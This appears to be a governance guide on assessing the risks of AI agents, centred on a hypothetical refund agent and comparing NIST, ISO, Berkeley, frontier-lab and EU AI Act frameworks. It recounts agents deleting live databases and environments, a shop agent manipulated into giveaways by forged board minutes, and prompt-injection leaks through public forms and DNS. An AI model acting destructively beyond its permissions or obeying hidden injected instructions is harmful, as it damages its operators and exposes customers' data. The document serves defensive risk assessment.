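Suppose an assessor had looked at Kiro at the start of December. An old-style assessment of a coding agent would have listed faulty code and security flaws, with code review as the control. That would not have helped, because the damage came from deleting a live environment, not from faulty code. In an action-level assessment, the assessor would have listed "delete a live environment", found that one engineer's role was enough to allow it, and asked for a narrower role or a second person's approval, either of which could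 have stopped the outage.

But an ordinary access review would have found the same thing. The reviewer lists what each role may do and asks who needs to delete live systems, and the answer doesn't depend on whether a person, a script or an agent will use the role. Amazon's remedy, mandatory peer review for production access, is also standard change management. So whichever account of the blame is right, the Kiro case is not evidence that companies need a new AI framework.

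An engineer with the same role may have been less likely to choose deletion. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but it has an obvious interest in that conclusion. Even if agents do delete things more readily, the remedy would still be the role review and the second signature, though both would be more urgent.

*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes a similar but smaller case from that year. The engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to update a website. Because of a set-up error on a new laptop, the agent mistook the live system for something safe to delete and erased it, along with years of course data. AWS support helped Grigorev restore the data. Claude Code already had a setting that makes it ask before certain actions, and Grigorev later wrote that letting the agent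 carry out changes from start to finish had removed the safety checks.

The shop could easily repeat Amazon's mistake. If it runs the refund agent under a manager's login to save time, the agent gets all of the manager's permissions. If the $200 limit exists only in the agent's instructions, the system won't block a larger refund.

### Anthropic's office shop, 2025

Project Vend, an experiment in which Claude ran a small office shop, is the closest of these cases to the refund agent because the shop's customers also wanted money from the agent. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, which lasted about a month in spring 2025. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and could search the web, keep notes, chat with customers, change checkout prices, and e-mail Anthropic's partner Andon Labs, which stocked the shelves and played the wholesaler.

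Customers talked the agent into giving them discount codes and free goods, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. It also quoted prices for metal cubes without looking up what they cost. When an employee pointed out that almost all its customers qualified for the 25 percent staff discount, the agent said it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. The shop lost money, and its net value fell most steeply when the agent bought a large batch of the cubes.

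The follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), used newer models and let the agent always see what it had paid for its stock. The agent still could not access a payment system, so every purchase had to involve a person. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic credits much of this improvement to procedures that made the agent check prices and delivery times before answering a customer.

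The second agent, which Anthropic installed as "CEO," was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, each of which cost the shop the entire sale. The CEO approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic notes that the CEO ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same blind spots.

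In November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* tried both versions in its newsroom. The reporter Joanna Stern's account, which To Vima republished, places the loss of over $1,000 under the first version, after nearly 70 journalists had gained access, whereas Gardhouse and colleagues attribute it to the improved system. One journalist got the first version to drop all prices to zero by citing a fake company rule. The improved version refused such requests for a while. Then a reporter produced forged minutes of a board meeting that suspended "all for-profit vending activities", and both agents accepted them and made everything free again.

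An old-style assessment before the first phase would have rated financial loss as likely but small, since the shop had only a modest starting balance, and would rightly have let the experiment go ahead. Scoring results would also have caught the failures. Gardhouse and colleagues stress that the failures "did not consist of a single erroneous output", but anyone who checked the shop's profit each week would have noticed them. Anthropic could have learned from the old assessment that the shop was losing money, but the only remedy it offers is a smaller budget.

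"Change a price" would have stood out in an action-level assessment because the agent could do it alone, every customer had a reason to ask for it, and nobody could recover a snack after it was eaten. The natural control is checkout software that rejects any price below cost. This would also have defeated the forged minutes, because it would reject a price of zero whatever the agent believed about the board. An assessor could have anticipated the problem before the newsroom test from the first phase's results, which Anthropic had published in June.

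A limit on purchases would not have been enough, because it doesn't cover giveaways. Futurism's *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine* reports that the agent in the newsroom was eventually allowed to place orders of up to $80 on its own. A PlayStation 5 costs several times that, so a person may well have approved the one it bought. The agent then gave the console away, although the newsroom later returned it.

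The rise in refunds under the CEO points to a weakness in action-level assessment too. An assessor who had rated "give a discount" as risky and restricted it would have seen discounts fall and might have thought the problem solved, while the business lost the same money through refunds. Grouping actions by their effect is better. For the refund agent, "give the customer money" should cover refunds, as well as store credit and replacement goods if the shop ever adds them.

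### A data leak through public forms, 2025–26

Replit's and Amazon's agents did their damage without outsiders' involvement. The security company Capsule Security found that outsiders could use prompt injection to extract data through Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce, which companies use to build their own agents. The OECD's incident monitor lists the case as *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026). An attacker could hide instructions in text entered into a public form and make the agent that read it send out sensitive company data.

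To do this, the agent needed permission to read what strangers wrote and to look up company records, and a way to send information out. All three are normal for a customer-service agent. Claw Times reports that Capsule told Microsoft about the flaw in Copilot Studio on 24 November 2025 and that Microsoft issued a patch on 15 January 2026. In April, Capsule disclosed that data could still get out. Salesforce said it had fixed the specific scenario, and by default its agents now ask a person to confirm actions involving e-mail.

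The damage is hard to establish. The OECD entry treats the case as actual harm, but its summary is AI-generated and it names no victim. It is safer to treat the case as a leak that researchers proved was possible in products on sale, rather than as a known theft.

A reasonable cut-off for a back-test of a Copilot Studio agent is 24 November 2025, since the danger was public by then. Hive Security describes EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers discovered in Microsoft's Copilot assistant in June 2025. An attacker could send the user an e-mail, and even if the user never opened it, Copilot would pass files from the user's company storage to the attacker when it summarised the mailbox.

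An old-style assessment would have included "privacy breach" and rated it severe. Testers would usually have asked the agent for other people's data a few hundred times and counted how often it revealed any, and the usual control would have been a filter on its replies. The agent could have passed that test perfectly and still leaked data, because the testers would have been checking its replies to them, while the leak started with a form and left in a message to someone else.

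An assessor who listed the agent's actions and asked how an outsider could manipulate each one would have had a better chance of catching the problem. The form accepts text from anybody, and nobody can undo a disclosure once the data have left. That suggests that a person should confirm outgoing messages, the control Salesforce later adopted, or that the agent should write only to addresses already on file. Rating each action separately might not have been enough, though, because reading a form and looking up a record both seem harmless until an agent can do both and then send an e-mail.

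Ordinary access control would have reduced the damage but not prevented it. The company could have limited the agent to the few records it needed, but an agent that answers customers needs some customer data, and an attacker could still have obtained that data. Of the four cases, this one best supports assessing agents differently from other software.

It also shows how an action list can fail. In September 2026, *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reported new weaknesses in Agentforce that researchers call SalesBleed. They again exposed customer records through prompt injection, but the data left through DNS, the system that computers use to look up internet addresses. An attacker can have stolen data written into an address and then read it from the record of look-ups. A confirmation step for e-mail doesn't protect against this. An assessor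 who had listed only the agent's official tools would probably have missed it, because people don't usually think of an address look-up as a way to send data.

The equivalent attack on the refund agent would be a ticket with a hidden instruction to e-mail another customer's address and order history to the sender. The agent has every permission it would need to do this.

### What incidents can't tell an assessor

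People tend to judge an event as more predictable once they know that it happened. This hindsight bias makes any framework look better in a back-test. Someone who has read about Replit will put "delete records" at the top of the list, but on 17 July it might have been one of forty things the agent could do. If the assessor marks 30 of the 40 as high-risk, a failure picked at random has a 75 percent chance of being among them, so a hit is little evidence that the framework works. Marking only four lowers the chance to 10 percent and makes a hit much stronger evidence. A back-test should therefore record how many actions each framework flagged as well as whether it flagged the right one.

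It also helps to have a colleague who doesn't know the outcome fill in the assessments. The colleague gets the facts up to the cut-off date, without the product's name, mixed with descriptions of similar agents that have had no known failure. If the framework produces the same warning for all of them, it can't distinguish dangerous agents from safe ones. Less famous incidents, or the company's own near misses, work better for this than cases as famous as Replit's, which many assessors will recognise.

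Selective reporting is harder to correct. The public knows about Replit because Lemkin posted the story as it happened, and about the newsroom shop because its customers were journalists. A firm that can quickly restore what its agent deleted has little reason to tell anyone. Security companies, however, have reason to publicize serious flaws in well-known products because doing so is good advertising. Other failures, such as the 2026 cases in which models entered real systems during tests, have no outside victim to complain.

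Even within one company, the record can change. Nolan describes internal Amazon documents from March 2026, seen by CNBC and the *Financial Times*, that originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". According to CNBC, the reference was removed before the meeting the document was prepared for. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that AI did not cause it.

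Incidents can also grow as people retell them. Amazon acknowledges that one service failed in one region. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, call it "a 13-hour AWS regional outage" and cite it as evidence that incidents are increasing. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) refers to at least two AWS outages, although Amazon says the second event happened elsewhere in the company. An assessor who simply counted database entries would treat disputed claims as facts.

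These gaps carry over into frameworks that rely on past cases. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* suggests that organisations keep a risk on their list only if academic research or industry case studies support it. This keeps the list short but removes any risk that companies have kept quiet about. If no firm has admitted that its agent closed customers' accounts by mistake, the shop would leave that risk off its list, even though the power to close accounts is the refund agent's most easily overlooked one.

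The most serious gap is that nobody counts the uses that cause no incident. Suppose that a company's engineers make 1,000 changes with an agent and 20,000 by hand in a year, and that three of the agent's changes and 30 of the manual ones cause an outage. The manual changes caused ten times as many outages, but the agent's rate is twice as high, 0.3 percent against 0.15 percent. Someone who knew only the number of outages would wrongly conclude that the manual changes were riskier. A reader would also need both rates to check Amazon's statement that it has seen no evidence of more mistakes with AI tools.

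So the shop can't use published incidents to fill in the likelihood column of an assessment. It will have to use its own logs, which at 5,000 tool calls a day will contain 150,000 calls after a month. Published incidents are much more useful for finding missing controls, because one well-documented case is enough to prove that an agent with certain permissions can do a certain kind of damage.

| Case | Old assessment | Action-level assessment | Missing control |
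|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Lists data loss and asks for a backup, which limited the damage | Flags deletion of live records without approval | Separate test and live databases (ordinary change management) |
| Kiro, December 2025 | Lists faulty code and asks for code review, which would not have helped | Flags deletion of a live environment | Narrower role and a second approver (ordinary access control) |
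| Project Vend, 2025 | Rates the loss as small and rightly accepts it; weekly profit reveals the failure | Flags price changes, but may miss the shift from discounts to refunds | Checkout software that refuses prices below cost |
| Leak through public forms, 2025–26 | Lists privacy breach, but tests only the agent's replies | Flags outgoing e-mail and text from strangers, but may miss hidden routes such as DNS | Approval or fixed recipients for outgoing messages, and limits on every other route out |

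## Check what general standards and company frameworks cover

A back-test finds only the gaps that past failures exposed. To find others, an assessor can check a framework against a list of agent risks, asking whether it names each risk, requires someone to assess it, and explains how. Frameworks often do some of these but not others. A guide may mention prompt injection in its introduction but never require a test for it. A duty to assess "all relevant risks" covers an agent closing customer accounts, but few readers will think of that. And if a document requires a security test without describing one, one company could comply by sending its agent twenty hostile messages and another by sending two thousand.

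The assessor should record the passage that supports each answer and leave the cell empty if there is none. It is better to search by meaning than by keyword because banks, vendors, assessors and regulators all describe agents in their own terms, according to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026). For example, a search for "tool call" will find nothing in a standard from 2023, although the standard's clauses on human oversight may still apply.

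### Where the list of risks comes from

The product is the best source for a list of risks. For the refund agent, the earlier sections suggest at least five: it pays before anyone has checked, it obeys instructions hidden in a ticket, it has permissions its purpose doesn't need, it does something nobody can undo, and nobody can stop it in time. Published lists are useful for finding risks the shop has forgotten.

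The best-known list of AI agent risks is the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published in December 2025 by OWASP, a software security foundation. It includes attackers taking over an agent's goals, misuse of its tools, false entries planted in its memory, and failures that spread from one step or agent to the next. Because the list is mainly about security, it is easy to overlook mistakes that no attacker caused, such as refunding the wrong one of two similar orders.

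*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) offers ten principles for managing agents. One is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the permissions it needs. Others require that people can trace an agent's identity, audit its work and interrupt it, and that groups of agents stay stable when they work together. An assessor can turn each principle into a risk by asking what happens if it fails. For instance, without least privilege, the agent can close accounts. Some principles are easy to apply with existing tools, but others, especially those about groups of agents, are still research topics. The shop has only one agent, so it can drop the row on multi-agent stability if it records why.

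Developers worry about more ordinary things. In *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of people who build agent products, a developer of customer-support agents put unexplainable and untraceable actions first. An engineer in finance included "function calling hallucination", in which a model makes up a tool call or its details. These individual opinions don't show how common the problems are. But a refund issued against an invented order number belongs on the shop's list, and the shop would not have found that risk in a list of attacks.

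### Three general documents

The NIST framework divides its advice into four functions. Govern covers policies and responsibilities, Map covers context and possible harms, Measure covers testing, and Manage covers the response. Its 72 subcategories are short statements of what an organisation should achieve, such as having a process for human oversight. The Generative AI Profile adds twelve risk areas and suggests actions for them. ISO/IEC 42001 has a set of mandatory clauses, an annex of controls from which a company chooses, and further annexes of guidance. Applied to the five risks of the refund agent, the check gives roughly this result:

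| Risk | NIST framework (2023) | Generative AI Profile (2024) | ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays before anyone has checked | Map 3.5: define, assess and document human oversight | "Human-AI configuration", largely about how people rely on the system | Guidance lists "level of automation" as a source of risk |
| Obeys instructions hidden in a ticket | Measure 2.7: evaluate security and resilience, without naming this attack | Names prompt injection and suggests testing with simulated attacks | Only the general duty to assess AI risks |
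| Has permissions its purpose doesn't need | Map 3.3: document the scope of the application | No risk area of its own | A control on keeping to the intended use |
| Does something nobody can undo | Map 5.1: rate the likelihood and magnitude of each impact | No risk area of its own | A duty to assess impacts on people and society |
| Nobody can stop it in time | Manage 2.4: have a way to disengage or deactivate the system | Suggests setting criteria for deactivation | Controls on monitoring and event logs |

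A company that followed the NIST framework carefully would have to consider oversight, security, scope and shutdown, so the general frameworks partly cover agents. They give much less guidance on how to assess these areas. Only the Generative AI Profile has anything close to a test, for prompt injection, and the assessor must still decide what to attack and how often. None of the three includes a separate rating of whether anyone can undo an action, or a comparison of the agent's permissions with its purpose. The shop could meet Map 3.3 by documenting the scope as "refund requests" and still leave the agent able to close accounts.

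The Generative AI Profile is the newest of the three and, for this purpose, the least helpful. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) lists the Profile's twelve areas: information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; confabulation (false statements made with confidence); dangerous, violent or hateful content; data privacy; environmental impacts; harmful bias and homogenisation; human-AI configuration; information integrity; information security; intellectual property; obscene or abusive content; and the value chain of components. Most of these concern what a system might write or show. The refund agent could send $200 to the wrong customer with a polite, accurate and unbiased e-mail, and none of the twelve areas would quite describe the error.

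ISO/IEC 42001 is stronger on timing. A company must repeat its risk assessment at planned intervals and whenever significant changes occur, so adding a new tool should lead to a new assessment. This partly answers the complaint by Gardhouse and colleagues that risk ratings go out of date after launch. The standard also forbids, at least on paper, filing a risk map and reopening it only when something goes wrong, which Speeki's *Mapping your AI risk landscape* calls "actively dangerous" for agents.

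An independent auditor can certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001, which isn't possible with NIST's voluntary guide, but the certificate covers only the company's management. Galdon Clavell and colleagues write that the standard governs whether an organisation has a policy or a procedure for assessing impacts, "not what a model does when tested". A shop whose agent supplier is certified knows that the supplier has a procedure, but not whether anyone tried to talk the agent into a $2,000 refund.

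NIST's draft revision keeps the 72 subcategories, so the numbers in the table should remain usable. However, the shop should repeat the check on the new wording before relying on the old result.

### The Eticas mapping

Eticas, a company that audits AI systems, has done a similar exercise on a larger scale. In July 2026 Galdon Clavell and colleagues, who work there, compared the company's own list of AI risks with 18 outside frameworks. One of its eight public categories is "Agentic AI", which covers autonomous actions, the use of tools, and failures among groups of agents. For each framework, the table in the paper records the best match for any risk in the category:

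| Best match for "Agentic AI" | Frameworks |
|---|---|
| Close | AIUC-1, the Cloud Security Alliance's Agentic Profile, the OWASP list, IBM's AI Risk Atlas, AIR 2024 |
| Weaker only | EU AI Act, NIST framework |
| None | ISO/IEC 42001, the Generative AI Profile and nine others |

AIUC-1, a certification standard from 2025, is specifically for agents. So are OWASP's list and the documents from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. IBM's atlas is a general catalogue with a section on agents.

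The NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 both have close matches for six of the other seven categories in Eticas's list, including bias, privacy and security. So the fact that NIST and ISO describe procedures while Eticas lists harms doesn't fully explain why they lack a close match for agents.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues attribute the gap to the frameworks' age. They argue that standards and laws take years to negotiate, while agents became common in about eighteen months. There is some truth in this, but newer frameworks don't always do better. The second version of China's AI safety governance framework came out in September 2025 and the fourth version of MIT's AI Risk Repository in 2026, but the table lists neither as a match for agents.

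The paper is also inconsistent about AIR 2024, a catalogue of 314 risk types taken from eight government regulations and sixteen company policies. The table marks AIR 2024 as a close match. According to the text, however, only AIUC-1, the Agentic Profile, OWASP's list and IBM's atlas cover agents directly, and all of them date from 2025 or later. If the table is right, regulations and policies written before agents were widespread already covered some of the relevant risks, and age explains less than the paper suggests. Otherwise, the table has an error in the row that matters most to the paper's argument. Outsiders can't easily check which is right because Eticas keeps the citations behind each match in its internal version.

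There are other reasons to treat the table as a starting point. Eticas's auditors made the matches by hand, and the paper calls them tentative. The company sells audits and keeps most of its testing method private, so it gains if customers believe the public standards are incomplete. The paper discloses this interest. The scoring is also generous in one respect, because a framework that closely matches a single agent risk gets the same mark as one that closely matches them all.

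In another respect, the table understates what the documents cover. Eticas files several of OWASP's agent risks under "Security and Misuse", where ISO/IEC 42001 and the Generative AI Profile both have close matches. It puts over-reliance and the loss of meaningful human control in a different category, which it hasn't yet published and which the table leaves out. So "none" in the agent row doesn't mean that a document contains nothing useful for an agent. The Generative AI Profile has no match in that row, yet it is the only one of the three general documents that names prompt injection, which an assessor relying on the table would have missed.

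### What it takes to explain how

The same paper has a useful example of how a document can explain the assessment of a risk. Galdon Clavell and colleagues complain that there are at least 74 lists of AI risks and that almost all only name them. They then take one risk, the leaking of personal data, and show how to grade it. They use published results for an old version of GPT-4, in which testers put people's e-mail addresses into the conversation and then tried to get the model to reveal them. With no example to copy, the model never did. After one example of a disclosure, it revealed the address in 51 percent of trials, and after three examples, in 84 percent.

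Eticas converts each rate into a score from 0 to 5 and grades the model by its worst score, here an E. The average of the three rates is 45 percent, which would have hidden both the safe result and the very poor one. By the paper's count, seven outside frameworks cover this risk. The test, the measure and the thresholds give assessors a practical way to check for it.

The method needs one correction before the shop copies it. Eticas calls its 0-to-5 score "severity", but in this example the score measures likelihood, because it depends on how often the model leaked. A 51 percent chance of leaking an address already on a public website is less serious than a 5 percent chance of leaking the address of someone in hiding. Eticas partly allows for this by saying that a single leak may deserve a higher score in regulated settings. Scoring likelihood and severity separately would be simpler.

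The example is also about what a chatbot says. Eticas has run its full method on privacy and bias. The paper describes executable tests for five areas, and agents aren't one of them. By its own standard, the company has named the risks of agents but hasn't yet published a way to grade them.

### Can a general process be extended?

Many people who work with the NIST framework would reply that it is meant as a process, not a list of agent risks, and that a company can apply it to agents as easily as to chatbots. The Cloud Security Alliance's Agentic Profile, one of the close matches in the Eticas table, supports this view because it extends the NIST framework.

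The University of California, Berkeley has adapted the framework twice. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) applies it to large general-purpose models, and the Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile (Madkour, Newman and colleagues, February 2026) applies it to agents. According to the agentic profile's launch notice, Bay Area Science's *Introducing the Agentic AI Risk Management Profile*, agents present many of the same risks as other advanced AI, but their independence adds new ones. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) describes the additions in detail.

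Under Govern, a company should have policies on which decisions it delegates to an agent, which tools the agent may use, and whether the agent may set itself new sub-goals. The profile sorts agents into six levels of autonomy, from L0, where a person is in direct control, to L5, where users only observe. At the top two levels, the company needs an emergency shutdown, full activity logs and permissions tied to roles. Buyers should write safeguards for agents into their contracts and require vendors to disclose the level of autonomy, which is practical advice for a shop that buys its agent. But the level alone is a poor measure of risk. Nobody approves the refund agent's steps in its initial setup, so it would be at or near L5. Cutting the refund limit from $200 to $5 would reduce the risk without changing that level.

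The most valuable addition to Map is the principle that an agent's risk is more than the sum of its functions, because new dangers appear when capabilities combine. An assessor applying this principle to the agents that leaked data through public forms would have looked at their permissions together. The profile also recommends points at which a person must step in. According to Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy*, these may depend on how long the agent has worked unsupervised, how many calls it has made to other software, or whether a request falls outside its scope.

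For Measure, the profile recommends testing the agent in realistic conditions, including partial system failures and tight deadlines, and comparing its results with human performance on similar tasks and with its own past results. It also recommends checking the fixed protections outside the model before testing the model's resistance to manipulation. The shop could start by sending a $201 refund to its payment software to see whether it is rejected. If the software rejects the refund, it matters much less whether a customer can persuade the agent to attempt one.

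The advice on Manage is the most detailed. Agents should have only the permissions they need. An agent that tries to access data outside its scope should be shut down automatically, and the company should find the cause before switching it back on. The company may also withdraw a single permission, so the shop could stop refunds for an hour while the agent went on answering questions. Companies should monitor in real time any agent that takes high-stakes, irreversible actions. They should also report incidents to public databases, which would make the public record of failures far less patchy.

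The profile does much better than the 2023 framework on the coverage check. It names nearly all the risks on the shop's list, recommends that companies assess them, and in several places explains how. But the advice needs adapting to a small product. For example, the profile recommends that a person approve any communication sent outside the company. If the refund agent sends one e-mail per ticket and each takes 30 seconds to approve, someone would spend more than eight hours a day on approvals, mostly of harmless confirmations. Much of the profile deals with dangers that hardly concern a shop, such as agents that copy themselves or help to build weapons. It also says that many methods for measuring risk are still immature and that managing agents costs more than managing general-purpose AI.

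Stanford Law School published a harsher critique. The critic calls the profile the most comprehensive public framework for agents, but objects that its controls rely on agents taking separate steps that a person can review. An agent plans, calls tools and hands tasks to other agents within a single run, so the important decisions may already have been made by the time a threshold brings in a person. Shutting down one agent also doesn't stop others to which it has already passed work. The critic recommends that a person authorise sensitive actions before they happen.

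The objection about thresholds is right for the refund agent, which makes about five calls per ticket. A rule that stops it after 20 calls would let it finish four tickets, and pay up to $800, before anyone looked. But the critic is wrong to treat all the profile's checks as retrospective. Approval of outgoing messages and the profile's recommended check of an agent's plan both happen before a message is sent. The critic is also wrong that agents leave no room for a pause. However the refund agent plans, it has to send each refund to the payment software as a separate request, and the software can hold that request until a person approves it. The critic is also promoting an alternative, a catalogue of 48 controls.

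Claims that a product "aligns with NIST" deserve more suspicion than the profile does. Microsoft's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0) — Alignment Assessment*, published in July 2026, compares the company's toolkit for governing agents with the four functions. It describes itself as an internal self-assessment and tells organisations to carry out their own. Such a comparison can show that the toolkit can log or block actions, but the shop still has to find out whether anyone has switched those features on for its agent.

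The defenders are right that a general process can be extended, and the Berkeley profile is good evidence of this. However, nearly all of the profile's guidance on delegated authority, tools and combined capabilities had to be added to the original framework. An assessor should ask whether a company that says it "follows the NIST framework" used such an extension or only the original 72 subcategories.

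### NIST's own work on agents

NIST was working on agents before the Berkeley profile appeared, but has so far produced more consultation than guidance. In January 2026 it published a request for information on the security of AI agents, with comments due by 9 March (NIST, 2026). The questions included how to limit and monitor an agent's access in the place where it runs, which is what the shop needs to know about account closures.

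By then NIST had started a wider programme, the *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), launched on 17 February. It aims to support industry-led technical standards, encourage open protocols that let agents work together, and fund research on security and on how agents prove their identity. NIST (2026) also promised meetings from April on what holds back AI use in particular sectors.

*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), published in May, found wide agreement in the responses on security that agents bring new threats and that these threats discourage companies from using agents. Respondents also widely agreed that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting. This fits the back-tests, in which ordinary access control would have prevented the Amazon outage but not the leak through public forms. Respondents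 wanted the government to provide guidance on implementation, among other things.

NIST's control overlays would meet that request most directly. An overlay selects controls from SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security controls, and adapts them for a particular kind of system. An overlay for agents could specify which access rules, logs and approvals the shop should put in place, supplying much of the method that the 2023 framework leaves out.

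No such overlay exists yet. After consulting on the idea in August 2025, NIST planned to cover one type of use at a time and to issue a first public draft early in the fiscal year that began that October. It started with predictive AI, the type least like an agent, and released an annotated outline for discussion in January 2026. The outline assumes that an organisation already has the catalogue's standard controls for moderate-impact systems (NIST, 2026), but many small firms won't have them. On 20 October 2026, the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still offered only the predictive outline for download and listed overlays for single agents and for groups of agents as proposed uses. The latest change listed there was a new name, adopted to comply with the executive order on "super intelligence", which NIST dates to 29 September and the OCC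 dates to October.

Two other publications from October cover parts of the subject. NIST, NSA and CISA's practices for handling incidents are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. Their definition of a control incident excludes actions that an attacker directed, so a refund agent that obeyed a hidden instruction would fall outside it. NIST is also publishing a series of blog posts on identifying agents and authorising their actions. The second is Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

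A company that must approve an agent now can use the draft revision of the main framework, take the details from an extension such as Berkeley's, and replace parts of it when an agent overlay appears.

### The AI companies' own frameworks

Someone may also tell the shop not to worry because the company behind the model has a safety framework. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. The companies revise these documents often, but all three follow a similar basic procedure. Each company identifies capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, sets thresholds for them, tests its most advanced models, and strengthens safeguards as a model approaches or reaches a threshold.

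The 2025 versions covered much the same capabilities. Anthropic had thresholds for models that help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and for models that automate AI research. OpenAI tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind covered weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and the large-scale manipulation of people, and added levels for reasoning that might allow a model to undermine human control.

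None of these tests what an ordinary product does with its permissions. OpenAI's April 2025 framework shows the difference in scale most clearly. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The refund agent, which can pay out at most $60,000 a day, would need more than 4,500 years to reach even $100 billion.

That isn't a fault in the frameworks, which exist to prevent catastrophes. The parts about models that escape human control are the most relevant to the shop, because a model that evades monitoring in a laboratory might also do so at work. But like any rating of the model alone, they would give the same result whether the shop let the agent pay customers or only draft replies for staff to send.

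So the companies' frameworks should get an empty cell in the coverage check for nearly every risk on the shop's list. The companies publish more relevant evidence in the system cards that accompany new models. These often report how well a model resists prompt injection, which can help the shop choose between models. But the developer ran those tests with its own tools and instructions, so the shop will have to repeat them with a payment system attached.

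## Check what the EU AI Act and other laws require

A shop must comply with the laws that apply to it, whichever voluntary framework it follows. The EU AI Act is the most detailed of these laws. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that it covers anyone who places an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are based, and systems whose output people use in the EU. An American shop whose refund agent serves customers in France should therefore assume that the Act applies.

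The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* puts the legal questions in a useful order. The first are whether the product is an AI system and what its intended purpose is. The next is whether it is a regulated product or the safety part of one. If it is neither, the company checks whether its use is on the Act's list of sensitive uses and whether an exemption applies. The last question is whether the system was on the market before the rules started. A company also needs to know whether it is the system's provider or its deployer, because the two have different duties.

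### Is an agent an AI system?

The Act doesn't define "agent". The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that agents are not a separate category and that the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model cover them. Under the Act, an AI system works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as decisions, that "can influence physical or virtual environments". The refund agent easily fits this definition because it reads a ticket, decides whether to pay and moves money.

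*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) goes through the definition element by element and reaches the same conclusion. It adds that lawmakers deliberately regulated systems rather than technical designs so that the definition wouldn't need updating each time the technology changed.

This settles whether the Act applies to agents, but not whether it is adequate for them. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary". According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Act's Advisory Forum was in November 2026 still discussing agents as a possible topic for its future work.

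Some rules apply to the refund agent whatever its risk class. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots and other interactive systems have had to tell people that they are dealing with AI, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The Commission also considers the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities particularly relevant to agents. A refund agent that wore down confused elderly customers until they dropped valid claims might break the second ban, if the harm was significant. The supplier could not defend itself by saying it had sold the agent as a polite customer-service tool, because these bans cover a system's effects as well as its purpose.

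### Is it high-risk?

Most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product that needs an outside safety check under EU law, or a safety component of such a product. It can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only the uses listed under each area count.

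The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) take a system's intended purpose from the provider's instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. For classification under Annex III, the draft calls this purpose "the only relevant determinant". Having a human reviewer doesn't remove a system from the high-risk class, because human oversight is one of the requirements for high-risk systems.

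An agent's permissions don't determine its legal class either. If the shop raised the refund limit from $200 to $20,000, the agent could pay out up to $6 million a day at its usual pace, rather than $60,000, but its legal class would stay the same.

If a rule depends on how providers describe their products, they have a reason to describe them narrowly. The draft tries to prevent this for general-purpose systems. Suppose a supplier sells an agent for "any back-office task", but its terms of service prohibit use in hiring. That clause won't help if the supplier's website shows the agent sorting CVs. Even without such an advertisement, a supplier that presents its agent as broadly useful must exclude high-risk uses consistently in its instructions, contracts and sales materials. Otherwise the draft treats those uses as part of the intended purpose, especially if they are feasible and reasonably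 foreseeable given what the system can do.

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption that widely marketed systems are high-risk. It warns that the presumption may be hard to rebut because many suppliers advertise their products for recruitment or legal research. Gardhouse and colleagues welcome the draft as "much-needed clarity" because it had been unclear whether authorities could look past a provider's stated purpose.

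This part of the classification comes closest to accounting for the actions an agent can take. An agent with access to every company mailbox can foreseeably screen job applicants, so its supplier has to address that possibility. But the supplier can do so by rewriting its documents, without removing any of the agent's permissions. The draft also says that a system for evaluating tenders isn't high-risk merely because it could, in theory, evaluate a bid from a self-employed person.

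The European Commission's draft mentions agents by name when it discusses systems with several parts. One agent might copy CVs into a table, a second score them and a third write to the applicants. Under the draft, these agents count as a single system if their linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose, so a supplier can't escape the rules by splitting the work into harmless-looking pieces. The Berkeley profile also looks at combined capabilities, but it does so to find new dangers, while the draft uses them only to establish the system's purpose.

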